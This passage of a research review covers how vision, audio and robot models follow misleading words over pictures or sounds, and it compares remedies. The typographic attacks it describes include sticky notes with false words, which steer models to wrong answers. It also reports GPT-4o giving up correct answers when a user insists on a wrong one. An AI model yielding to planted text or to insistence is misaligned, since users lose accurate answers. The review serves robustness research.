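| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% |
| No text in the picture | 22.8% |
| Text in the picture, none of it repeated in the caption | 19.3% |
| Text in the picture, repeated or not | 7.1% |
| At least 30% of the caption's words visible | 3.1% |
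| All of the caption's words visible | 1.2% |

Text in the pictures did little harm unless the captions repeated it, in which case the encoders learned much less about objects. Encoders trained only on pictures with text were better at matching a picture of a word to that word. But this ability did not keep improving as captions repeated more of the text, perhaps because those captions were shorter.

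These experiments show that parrot captions teach reading at the expense of recognising objects. They don't show that an encoder will choose a written word over an object it recognises. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, tested this with 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. Each of 99 encoders had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. Accuracy was on average 26 points lower than when the notes were blank. These are the results for one encoder design trained on different data:

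| Training data | Chose the object |
|---|---|
| CommonPool, unfiltered web pairs | 88.7% |
| CommonPool, captions that overlap with ImageNet's class names | 91.8% |
| CommonPool, pairs with high CLIP scores | 71.2% |
| LAION-2B | 69.2% |

Filtering by class names did no harm, so filtering itself can't explain the drop with CLIP scores. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that the CLIP model used as a filter passes on its own susceptibility. This is the best evidence that the choice of captions affects how models handle conflicts between words and images, as well as how they read.

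The filter can't be the original cause, because OpenAI's own CLIP models follow the notes even more. One chose the object only 33.9 percent of the time. If parrot captions explain this too, they must have been common in OpenAI's data from the start.

How well an encoder reads is also a poor guide to whether it will choose the word or the object when the two conflict. Lin and colleagues tested an encoder trained on the large unfiltered CommonPool and found an average cosine similarity of 0.338 between pictures of words and the words themselves, higher than CLIP's 0.317. Yet the CommonPool encoder that Westerhoff and colleagues tested mostly chose the object. Cosines from different encoders are hard to compare, but an encoder's choice depends on how strongly it matches the picture to the word relative to the object.

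### Unequal practice with words and pictures

In a typical generative model, the language model learns from text alone before its developers connect it to an image or sound encoder. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that people have taken in 30 to 400 million words by age 20, three to five orders of magnitude fewer than a large language model's training data contains. According to the practice account of Stroop interference, such a heavily trained text pathway should overpower a newer one that starts from pictures or sound.

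This fits Billa's finding that GPT-4o and Gemini could follow an instruction about which of two texts to trust, but often failed when one of the sources was a recording. However, models can come to favour words without building on a language model already trained on text. Lin and colleagues trained encoders from scratch, and these still learned to rely on writing. In Hou and colleagues' version of the Stroop task, the colour label and the misleading word were both text, and many language models still confused them.

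Larger language models are also less easily misled, not more. Westerhoff and colleagues tested three sizes of LLaVA that all use the same image encoder, the one that chose the object 33.9 percent of the time on its own. They also tested three sizes of Gemma 3:

| Model | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 (7, 13 and 34 billion parameters) | 58.4% | 58.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) | 58.1% | 52.0% | 81.7% |

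The largest models did better than the small ones, which would not be expected if practice with language only strengthened the influence of words. Deng and colleagues found the same trend for false text in the prompt. A stronger language model may be better at working out that the question is about the object, which would correspond to a stronger task signal in Cohen and colleagues' network. Practice with language could then strengthen both the word's influence on the answer and the model's ability to override it.

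Model size is only a rough measure of practice with text, and models of different sizes also differ in other ways. A cleaner test would train copies of one language model on different amounts of text, train them all on the same pictures, and compare how often they follow false words in the prompt and in the picture.

### Training on transcription

A sentence has the same transcript whether the speaker is laughing or whispering. Learning to transcribe therefore doesn't directly train the encoder of a speech recogniser such as Whisper to keep that difference. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that training and testing audio models on transcription makes them more likely to favour words, but they don't test the idea.

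Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, tested whether Whisper discards speaking style. They used recordings of four speakers saying the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered. A linear probe trained on three speakers and tested on the fourth identified the style with 50 percent accuracy in the first layer of Whisper's encoder, compared with 14 percent for guessing. Accuracy rose to 83 percent in layer 24 and was still 82 percent in the last layer. So the encoder makes speaking style easier to identify, even though it was trained only to transcribe.

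Speech encoders preserve other features of the voice less well. Li and colleagues found that information about pain faded inside two encoders derived from Whisper, and Pang and colleagues found that pitch, volume and speed were often easier to read from the early or middle layers than from the last one. A whisper or a laugh changes the sound of every word, so an encoder may have to represent it to recognise the words at all, whereas the exact pitch matters less for recognising them.

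Pang and colleagues' retraining experiments help to separate a loss in the encoder from a failure to use what is left. They trained Qwen2-Audio further on questions about voices, once with only the encoder's last layer as input and once with several earlier layers as well. These are its scores on VoxParadox, where speakers describe their own voices falsely:

| Task | Before | Retrained, last layer only | Retrained, earlier layers added |
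|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 14.0% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| Pitch | 26.5% | 36.5% | 99.5% |

Most of the improvement on emotion came without the earlier layers, so the last layer already contained much of the necessary information. Almost all of the improvement on pitch depended on the earlier layers.

Other kinds of training besides transcription may also cause this loss. Pang and colleagues saw the same pattern in HuBERT, a speech encoder whose standard training uses no transcripts. CLAP, which learns to match sounds with descriptions, was the exception, preserving the voice better in its deeper layers.

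### Training a model to speak

Koduru and colleagues also asked three audio language models to describe the tone of each recording, and measured whether the answers depended on the sentence or the style. Their measure uses normalised mutual information (NMI), which runs from 0, when knowing one thing tells you nothing about another, to 1, when each determines the other:

content share = NMI(answer, sentence) / [NMI(answer, sentence) + NMI(answer, style)]

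For Qwen2-Audio, this is 0.2335 / (0.2335 + 0.0056), or 97.7 percent. The measure is biased towards the sentence because there are many more sentences than styles. However, the difference between Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni remained when Koduru and colleagues grouped the sentences into seven kinds.

| | Qwen2-Audio | Chroma | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy for style, best encoder layer | 82% | 85% | 85% |
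| Probe accuracy for style, last layer of the model | 79% | 60% | 74% |
| Answers that name the right style | 19.7% | 22.6% | 53.7% |
| Content share | 97.7% | 84.4% | 27.2% |

Given the sentence "Go to hell!", Chroma answered "angry" for all seven styles, while Qwen2.5-Omni correctly identified the whispered and sad versions.

Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni have almost the same encoder, but Qwen2-Audio ignored style. Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen2.5-Omni's training to produce speech as well as text, which they say preserves information about style through the language model. Their probes count against that explanation, because style was slightly easier to read from the last layer of Qwen2-Audio than from that of Qwen2.5-Omni. Chroma was also trained to imitate voices, and it still followed the words. The two Qwen models also have different projectors and language models,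 so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

The ranking is reversed on VoxParadox, where Qwen2.5-Omni scored 8.0 percent and Qwen2-Audio scored 14.9 percent. This may be because most of the sentences in Koduru and colleagues' recordings don't describe the voice, while those in VoxParadox contain a false answer to the question. All three models gave the same answer in every style for only a few of Koduru and colleagues' sentences, and those contained an explicit emotion word, such as "Happy reading!" Training a model to speak may make it more sensitive to tone without teaching it to reject a wrong answer in the words.

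### How one cue can crowd out another

When two cues both predict the right answer in training, a network may learn only one of them. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved this for a simple network that has a separate encoder for each kind of input and adds up their outputs. Early in training, the strength *s* of each cue grows roughly according to

s(t + 1) = s(t) + c · s(t)^(q − 1)

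where *c* is treated here as a constant and *q* is at least 3. The important feature is that a cue's growth rises faster than its strength. If growth were merely proportional to strength, a cue that started out twice as strong would stay twice as strong.

Suppose a network learns to name animals from labelled photographs, and the label is always correct. With *q* = 3 and *c* = 1, each round of training adds the square of the current strength:

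| Round | Strength of the word | Strength of the picture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.21 | 7.0 |

If a strength of 1.50 is enough to answer the training questions correctly, learning nearly stops at round 6, because training changes a network only to the extent that it still makes errors. The picture's strength stays near 0.21, though it would have passed 1.50 by round 12 if the network had been trained without the labels. The trained network does well until it is given a photograph with a false label.

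In Huang and colleagues' proof, each cue's starting strength is random. The cue with the stronger signal is more likely to win, but the other always has some chance, and the winner can differ between classes of object. The researchers also trained a network to classify items from both pictures and text. Afterwards, its picture encoder was useless on its own for some classes, such as "fabric", although an encoder trained only on pictures classified them fairly well.

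The proof doesn't cover the usual generative model, which starts with an encoder and a language model that are already trained. In that case the head start isn't random, because the language model often has it. Unequal practice and competition can therefore work together, but they make different predictions. If competition is responsible, what the model learns should depend on whether the two cues appear together. Training on pictures without informative text, or with text that is often wrong, should then help the model learn to use the pictures, even if the total amount of practice with text stays the same.

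Two findings that Xie and Alanwar cite fit this explanation. Three models tested on twelve sets of questions about pictures gave many of the same answers even when blurring hid the picture completely, so the questions must often suggest the answer. During reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, some video models stopped using the video unless a penalty discouraged this before the habit had formed. Competition between cues would predict that timing matters, because once one cue has reduced the errors, the model has little error left from which to learn to use the other.

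### Deference to the user

After learning from large collections of text and pictures, most generative models go through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and suitable replies. A model that learns to be helpful this way may also learn to accept what the user says. The best sign of this so far is Zhang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o gave up more correct answers in response to simple insistence on a wrong answer than in response to invented evidence for it.

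Deference to the user can't be the whole explanation for text dominance. Teker and colleagues found strong word-following in CLIP and SigLIP-2, which have no instruction tuning and no user to defer to. Words on sticky notes also misled most of the generative models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested, even though such words aren't statements by the user.

A deferential model should also comply when the user tells it to ignore the word. But Qwen2-VL, which Teker and colleagues describe as the most heavily instruction-tuned of their six generative models, was less accurate when told to ignore the word than when asked a short question about the ink. They suggest that mentioning the word drew attention to it. Accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 percent across nine other wordings, so the model could do the task well with some prompts. These results look more like unreliable control than deference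 to the user.

Researchers could isolate deference to the user by showing a model the same false sentence as the user's view, as a caption, or as a comment from an unknown website, both before and after instruction tuning. If deference is the cause, the model should follow the sentence most often when it is presented as the user's view, and this difference should appear mainly after tuning. If the untuned model follows all three versions equally often, the cause is more likely a general tendency to reuse text from the prompt.

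### Robots that ignore their instructions

If training simply made models favour words, a robot controlled by such a model should follow written instructions even when the scene suggests something else. Xie and Alanwar tested this in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. The model that chooses the arm's movements, called a policy, receives camera pictures and an instruction.

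The tasks differ in how much the instruction adds. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so the policy can't tell from the picture which of them to do. In LIBERO-Object, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so the picture alone identifies it. The difference can be expressed with entropy, *H*, which measures uncertainty in bits:

information added by the instruction = H(task | scene) − H(task | scene, instruction)

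If the ten tasks are equally likely, the instruction adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, in LIBERO-Goal. In LIBERO-Object it adds nothing.

Xie and Alanwar kept each scene as it was and replaced its instruction with that of another task the robot could do there. They tested two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5:

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the instruction identifies the task: does the new task | 97% | 97% |
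| The layout identifies the task: does the new task | 0–1% | 28% |
| The layout identifies the task: does the scene's usual task | 97–100% | 30% |
| The layout identifies the task: succeeds at the usual task when the instruction is unreadable | 97–100% | 62–72% |

In LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT ignored the instruction completely and did as well with gibberish as with a proper sentence. But it did use language in LIBERO-Goal, where it followed a paraphrase as reliably as the original sentence and still did the right task 74 percent of the time when only the content words were left. When given gibberish there, it defaulted to one task, such as turning on the stove.

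A single version of this policy, trained on all the sets of tasks, behaved in much the same way as the versions trained separately. It followed the new instruction 98 percent of the time where the instruction was needed, and never where the layout identified the task. A fixed preference for words or pictures can't explain this, because the same network learned to depend on the instruction in one kind of scene and on the layout in another.

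The results also limit what unequal practice can explain. OpenVLA-OFT includes a language model with a great deal of practice on text, yet it still followed the picture over the words when the picture was sufficient. The translation account can't explain this by the type of output alone. The robot responded with movements rather than words, like Durgin's students when they pointed at colours, but it also did so in LIBERO-Goal, where it followed the words.

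Neither cue fully controlled π0.5, which completed the new task on 28 percent of trials, the usual one on 30 percent, and neither on the remaining 42 percent. Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference between the policies to their training recipes, but don't identify which part matters.

### The coloured tag

LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Object differ in more than how much information the instruction adds, so Xie and Alanwar tried to change only that. They trained OpenVLA twice on the LIBERO-Goal tasks. In one run, every picture from the main camera had a coloured square in the corner, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The square identified the task, so the information added by the instruction fell from 3.3 bits to zero, as in LIBERO-Object. If the added information determined what the policy used, the policy trained with the squares should have learned to ignore the instruction.

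After 15,005 training steps, the policy trained with squares had not learned to follow them. When the square and the instruction conflicted, it followed the instruction on 92 percent of trials, compared with 93 percent for the policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it did the task the square indicated on only 7 to 8 percent of trials, close to the 3 to 6 percent that the other policy achieved by chance. Removing the square or changing its colour made a difference of at most 5 points.

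Xie and Alanwar explain this as modality competition. The base model could already use instructions, which reduced the errors before the square had any influence. In LIBERO-Object, the policy relied on the layout because the image encoder already represented the arrangement of objects. This explanation is plausible, but they identified which cue had the advantage only after seeing which one the policy followed. Measuring how fast the policy learns from each cue alone would let them predict the result. Training with the square and unreadable instructions would also show whether the policy can learn to use such a small mark, which is uncertain because their method adjusts only a limited part of the network.

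The result is a problem for a simple version of the correlation account, in which a cue gains influence because it predicts the answer. The square predicted the task perfectly but had no influence on the policy. However, Algom and Chajut's full account also includes salience, and a small square in a corner is less conspicuous than the layout of a whole table. Enlarging the square to fill the background would test whether its low salience explains the result.

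The practice account fits better, because in both cases the network followed the cue it could already use. Xie and Alanwar compare this with a fluent reader who can't stop the word RED from slowing the naming of green ink. But that reader has learned both to read words and to name colours. Cohen and colleagues trained their network on words and colours separately, so heavy practice with words never prevented it from learning colours. MacLeod and Dunbar's volunteers practised their new shape names on white shapes, so no colour suggested a competing answer. By contrast, the policy with the square always had a usable instruction during training, and the square came to neither help nor interfere.

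Its behaviour is therefore more like a failure to learn than like Stroop interference. π0.5 is closer to the human case because it had learned to use both the layout and the instruction, and when they conflicted, it often failed to complete either task.

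## What reduces word-following, and at what cost

The cheapest remedy is to ask the question differently. Telling Qwen2-VL to ignore the written word worked less well than a shorter question about the ink, and results varied even more across the nine wordings that Teker and colleagues tried next. These are six of them:

| Key part of the prompt | Names the ink |
|---|---|
| "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" | 97% |
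| "Identify only the color of the ink used in the image." | 88% |
| "Return only the ink color shown in the image." | 83% |
| "name the color of the ink, not the written word" | 45% |
| "State the ink color of the letters." | 37% |
| "Ink color only" | 24% |

These scores seem to include the ten congruent pictures, so they slightly overstate how well the model resists the written word. Teker and colleagues attribute the high scores to specific, unambiguous wording, but "Ink color only" isn't vague. They also suggest that mentioning the written word draws attention to it, but the prompt that mentions it scored higher than several that don't. No simple rule separates the good prompts from the bad ones, so anyone who wants a reliable prompt has to test several on pictures with known answers, and the best one may not work on another model. The model's accuracy varied by 73 points between similar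 instructions, which would be surprising in people.

An instruction helps less when the false words are in the prompt. Deng and colleagues told two models to focus on the image, and accuracy with false text rose from 28.7 to 34.3 percent for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 50.8 to 54.8 percent for Qwen2-VL-7B.

### Warnings that only change the errors

Wang and colleagues compared a neutral prompt with two others on recordings that contain false spoken claims. One told the model to answer from the environmental sounds. The other also told it to check claims that might be false. These are the results for the neutral prompt and the warning, in percent:

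| Model and task | Accuracy, neutral | Accuracy, warning | Text-dominance rate, neutral | Text-dominance rate, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, which sound | 39.8 | 59.3 | 70.5 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni, which order | 58.4 | 85.1 | 41.6 | 14.9 |
| Audio Flamingo Next, which sound | 35.6 | 37.5 | 71.5 | 64.1 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini, which sound | 32.9 | 33.0 | 80.8 | 79.4 |
| MOSS-Audio, is a sound present | 65.7 | 64.9 | 67.5 | 24.1 |
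| Step-Audio-2-mini, timing relative to the speech | 78.9 | 56.3 | 21.1 | 43.7 |

The warning clearly worked for Qwen3-Omni. On the order of two sounds, it corrected 204 answers and spoiled only one.

MOSS-Audio followed the speech far less often after the warning, but was no more accurate. To see how this can happen, suppose 100 recordings each contain a siren and a voice that falsely mentions a dog, and the model has to detect whether a siren is audible and whether a dog is.

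1. With a neutral prompt, it answers "yes" to 70 percent of both questions. Its text-dominance rate on the dog questions is 70 percent. It gets 70 siren questions and 30 dog questions right, or 100 out of 200.
2. With a warning, it answers "yes" to only 20 percent of both. The text-dominance rate falls to 20 percent. It now gets 20 siren questions and 80 dog questions right, which is again 100 out of 200.

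The model now answers "yes" less often but is no better at detecting sounds. MOSS-Audio changed in much the same way. Its accuracy rose from 60.8 to 94.5 percent when the sound was absent but fell from 69.9 to 35.4 percent when the sound was present.

Step-Audio-2-mini got worse at judging whether a sound came before or after the speech. This task requires the model to use the speech as a reference point, and the prompts said so. Even so, the simpler instruction to answer from the sounds made 216 correct answers out of 760 wrong and corrected only 38 wrong ones. Wang and colleagues don't identify the cause, but the instruction may have made the model neglect speech it needed.

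### Choosing what a model learns from

An encoder trained on captions that repeat the writing in a picture learns to read but becomes worse at recognising objects, so developers can leave these picture-caption pairs out of the training data. *T-MARS* (2023), an early method for doing this, masks the writing in each picture, scores how well the rest matches the caption, and drops the pair if the score is low. A simpler filter compares the caption with the words that text-recognition software finds in the picture, but it keeps many unsuitable pairs because the software misreads the lettering.

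Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't repair an encoder that has already been trained. It probably also reduces reading ability somewhat, and it doesn't directly address false sentences in a prompt.

*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) applies selection to generative models, using a measure called visual information gain to concentrate training on material for which the picture matters. The resulting model was less affected by misleading text than a normally trained one and about as accurate on questions without it.

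### Fine-tuning on false text

Deng and colleagues instead fine-tuned two models on 1,000 examples, divided equally among five types: text without a picture, pictures without added text, and pictures with accurate, false or unrelated text. Accuracy on new questions about photographs, in percent, was:

| Added text | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, before | After | Qwen2-VL-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
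| None | 79.5 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Accurate | 92.3 | 87.6 | 92.8 | 87.0 |
| False | 28.7 | 71.3 | 50.8 | 82.7 |
| Unrelated | 79.4 | 77.3 | 83.7 | 84.0 |

Training on a thousand examples reduced word-following far more than an instruction did, but it also made the models use accurate text less. For Qwen2-VL, the loss from false text fell from 34.7 points to 1.5, and the gain from accurate text fell from 7.3 to 2.8. The model had mostly learned to give text less weight, whether it was right or wrong.

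Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the text is accurate. Based on the table, fine-tuning helps Qwen2-VL overall if less than about 85 percent of the relevant text is accurate, and LLaVA-NeXT if less than about 90 percent is. Above those levels, the original models do better. Accurate and false text were equally common in the fine-tuning examples, so the models may have learned to discount text to a degree that suits those examples better than ordinary use.

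Deng and colleagues also found that the text-only examples matter. Without them, a model may reject text indiscriminately. The benefits carried over unevenly to other kinds of pictures. Averaged over accurate, false and unrelated text, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rose from 46.4 to 72.3 percent on website brands but only from 41.0 to 41.6 percent on mathematical figures.

### Teaching a model to prefer the voice

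Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and rewards it for making the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Pang and colleagues used a common version, direct preference optimization (DPO). It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself:

s = log [P(better) / P(worse)] − log [P_frozen(better) / P_frozen(worse)]

loss = −log σ(β · s)

Here σ is the logistic function, and β, which they set to 0.1, controls how strongly each comparison counts. Suppose the frozen copy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.20 and a wrong one 0.60, while the model in training gives them 0.50 and 0.25. Then s = log 2 − log (1/3) = 1.79. The loss is 0.69 when the two models agree, and in this example it falls to 0.61.

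Pang and colleagues' retraining with earlier encoder layers used a "layer mixer", which blends them with the last layer, using weights that depend on the question. A question about pitch can therefore draw more on the earlier layers. These are the percentages of correct answers on VoxParadox:

| Training | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 | 14.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 34.8 | 45.7 |
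| Fine-tuning and DPO | 40.3 | 44.5 |
| Fine-tuning with the layer mixer | 60.0 | 68.7 |
| Fine-tuning with the layer mixer, and DPO | 65.2 | 72.3 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning and the mixer. DPO added between 3.7 and 5.5 points in three cases and subtracted 1.2 points in the other. Its effect may have been small partly because Pang and colleagues chose the worse answer at random from the wrong options, so it often wasn't the one the words suggested.

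The full treatment reduced Audio Flamingo 3's text-dominance rate from 68.5 to 22.6 percent. The words still influenced its answers, since 65 percent of its remaining errors matched them, compared with about 33 percent if the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options. The treatment did little harm to general speech understanding. On MMSU, a broad test of spoken language, Audio Flamingo 3's score fell from 51.4 to 50.6 percent, while Qwen2-Audio's rose from 50.8 to 55.4 percent.

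DPO compares two answers to the same recording, so a model can partly satisfy it by learning which answers tend to be right, without listening more closely. *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Cosgrove, Grace and Wang, 2026) addresses this by contrasting an intact recording with a distorted one. Reversing the recording, masking some of its frequencies and adding random noise worked best. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy rose by 14.0 points on a set of questions about audio and by 27.4 points on questions about whether a sound is present. These tests are not designed around false claims, so they are more direct evidence of better use of the sound than of resistance to misleading words.

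### Protecting what the model already does well

The clearest measurement of what voice training can damage comes from Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*. They trained small add-on matrices, called adapters, in the layers of two models where information about the voice fades. The training set had 103,878 questions about voices and sounds. A further 16,000 questions, mostly about what the speaker said, formed a "content anchor". On these, the training penalised any departure from the original model's answers:

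loss = error on the acoustic questions + 16 · KL(original ‖ adapted)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Peng and colleagues then tested the models on three kinds of question. Some need only the words, some concern the recording as a whole (such as the speaker's emotion), and some concern patterns within it (such as which word the speaker stressed). Accuracy, in percent, was:

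| Model | Training | Words | Whole recording | Patterns within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 12B | None | 78.3 | 34.7 | 35.4 |
| Gemma-4 12B | With the anchor | 79.1 | 53.6 | 66.2 |
| Gemma-4 12B | Without the anchor | 67.8 | 51.2 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | None | 83.4 | 56.7 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | With the anchor | 83.7 | 69.5 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Without the anchor | 77.8 | 70.3 | 83.6 |

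Without the anchor, the models lost 10.5 and 5.6 points on questions about the words. The anchor prevented this loss but reduced the improvement on patterns by about 5 points. With it, Qwen2.5-Omni overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 75.4 percent on patterns.

To check that the models had learned to use the voice, and not just the format of the questions, Peng and colleagues replaced each recording with a synthetic voice reading the same words. Before training, Qwen2.5-Omni scored only 1.8 points higher with the original recordings than with the synthetic ones on questions about patterns. After training, the difference was 38.9 points. The questions came from six existing benchmarks and were not designed to create conflicts between words and voice, so a test on false claims like those in VoxParadox would be a useful next step.

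### Contrastive decoding

Some remedies leave the model's training alone and correct its answer as it writes. Contrastive decoding runs the model twice, once with the real picture and once with a distorted or missing one, and uses the difference to find out what the picture contributes. Sicong Leng and colleagues introduced the visual version in 2024. Its central formula is:

corrected score = (1 + α) · score with the picture − α · score with the distorted picture

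The scores are the raw ones for each possible next token, and α sets the strength of the correction.

To see what this does to a false sentence in the prompt, suppose the picture contributes *v* to a token's score and the text contributes *t*, and that distortion removes *v* completely. The corrected score is then

(1 + α)(v + t) − α · t = (1 + α) · v + t

The picture's influence is multiplied by 1 + α, while the text's stays the same. If a photograph favours "yellow" by 1.5 and a false description favours "brown" by 2.0, "brown" normally wins by 0.5. With α = 1, the photograph counts for 3.0 and "yellow" wins by 1.0. If the photograph is dim and favours "yellow" by only 0.5, "brown" still wins, 2.0 to 1.0.

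The multiplier resembles the task unit in Cohen and colleagues' network, which makes the colour pathway more sensitive. But it is the same for a clear picture and a poor one, whereas an ideal observer would give a poor picture less weight. If the model misreads a blurred photograph, the multiplier amplifies the mistake.

Contrastive decoding brings modest gains. Li and colleagues tested it on five models, using questions with false descriptions. Accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +4.4 points on their own questions and rose by 0.8 to 2.8 points on yes/no questions. Their late-layer correction did better in all ten comparisons. Contrastive decoding also nearly doubled the time per token, and in four of the five models it increased the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* found that selective training worked much better than contrastive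 decoding against misleading text.

### Reasoning, cropping and replacing the words

The results from Pang and colleagues show little sign that step-by-step reasoning reduces word-following, though it gives a model the chance to notice a contradiction. Step-Audio-R1, which is trained to reason about sound, had the best score of their 12 models on ordinary questions about voices, at 54.5 percent, but scored only 17.5 percent on VoxParadox. There it counted speakers correctly 93 percent of the time but scored no more than 13 percent on any of the other nine tasks. Reasoning may help more with counting, which has natural steps, than with hearing a tone of voice. It can also lead a model to follow the word, as when Gemini 3 Flash decoded mirror writing and then used its meaning. A fair test would give one model the same conflicts with reasoning switched on and off.

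Code is more promising for properties that a program can measure, such as the ink colours that GPT-5 named on long Stroop lists.

Cropping should help only when the words and the evidence are in different places. A crop can remove a sticky note next to an apple, or the items beside the target in a flanker display, but it can't separate the word RED from the blue ink it is printed in.

Replacing the words avoids this problem. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) identify the writing in a picture that is likely to affect the answer and replace it with words unrelated to both the question and the picture. They do this twice, with different words, and check whether the model gives the same answer. If it does, the answer probably doesn't depend on the writing. In Stroop's terms, the method turns an incongruent trial into a neutral one. It needs no training or access to the model's internals, so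 it also works on commercial systems. Across four models, Lu and colleagues report a recovery rate of 67.9 to 75.0 percent and a harm rate of 0.5 to 1.1 percent. The method requires extra image editing and at least two runs of the model for each question.

### When reading is the task

A driver-assistance system that can't read speed limits is no safer than one that a sticker can fool. The cost of a remedy therefore depends on whether it leaves the words available when the question is about them:

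| Remedy | Where it acts | What it needs | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different wording | Prompt | Trials on each model | Accuracy, if the model starts to neglect useful speech or favour "no" |
| Filtering captions | Encoder's training data | Training from scratch | Reading |
| Fine-tuning on false text | Model's weights | About 1,000 examples | Use of accurate text |
| Training on voices | Model's weights | Large sets of labelled recordings | Answers about the words, without an anchor |
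| Contrastive decoding | Output scores | A second run for each token | Speed, and accuracy in captions |
| Replacing words in the picture | Input | Text detection and repeated runs | Speed, and probably reading |
| Disabling reading heads | Image encoder | A search for the heads | Reading |
| Late-layer correction | Output scores | Access to the layers | Answers that late layers had rightly changed |
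| Blocking attention to a claim | Language model | The claim's position | Use of the claim, and sometimes the whole task |
| Running a program | Outside the model | Tools | Little, but it only covers what a program can measure |

Hufe and colleagues recommend disabling the reading heads only where the risk of manipulated text outweighs the value of reading. Liu and colleagues' adaptive version suppresses only heads that respond unusually strongly, which protects performance on ordinary photographs. But a genuine road sign could trigger the suppression as easily as a misleading label, because the method responds to the presence of writing, not to the question.

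People adjust to the question, so someone who has just ignored the word RED to name its ink color can easily read the next word aloud. Among the remedies for models, instructions come closest to this, because a different question can change how the model uses the same picture. The layer mixer also adjusts to the question, but it selects among layers of sound and doesn't suppress words directly.

Fine-tuning a model resembles practice in people and has some of the same drawbacks. In a third experiment in 1935, Stroop had students practise naming the inks of conflicting words over several days. This reduced the words' interference but did not eliminate it. The practice also made the ink colours interfere more with reading, though this effect faded quickly once the students read again. Fine-tuned models similarly follow misleading words less but also make less use of accurate text. Unlike the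 students, they recover only with further training. The content anchor works somewhat like continuing to practise an old skill while learning a new one.

The other remedies have weaker parallels in people, or none. Blurring the writing is like squinting at a Stroop sheet, and having a program measure the ink is like using a colour meter. People can't answer the same question with and without looking and subtract one result from the other, or return to an earlier stage of processing. These methods can still be good engineering, but their success is weak evidence about whether models and people resolve conflict in the same way.

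A fair comparison of the remedies would need two questions about each input, such as what the label says and what the object is, or what the speaker said and how it sounded. A model that ignored words altogether would fail one question in each pair, whereas ignoring words would raise its score on tests that contain only misleading text. Peng and colleagues come closest to this paired design by scoring questions about words and voices separately.
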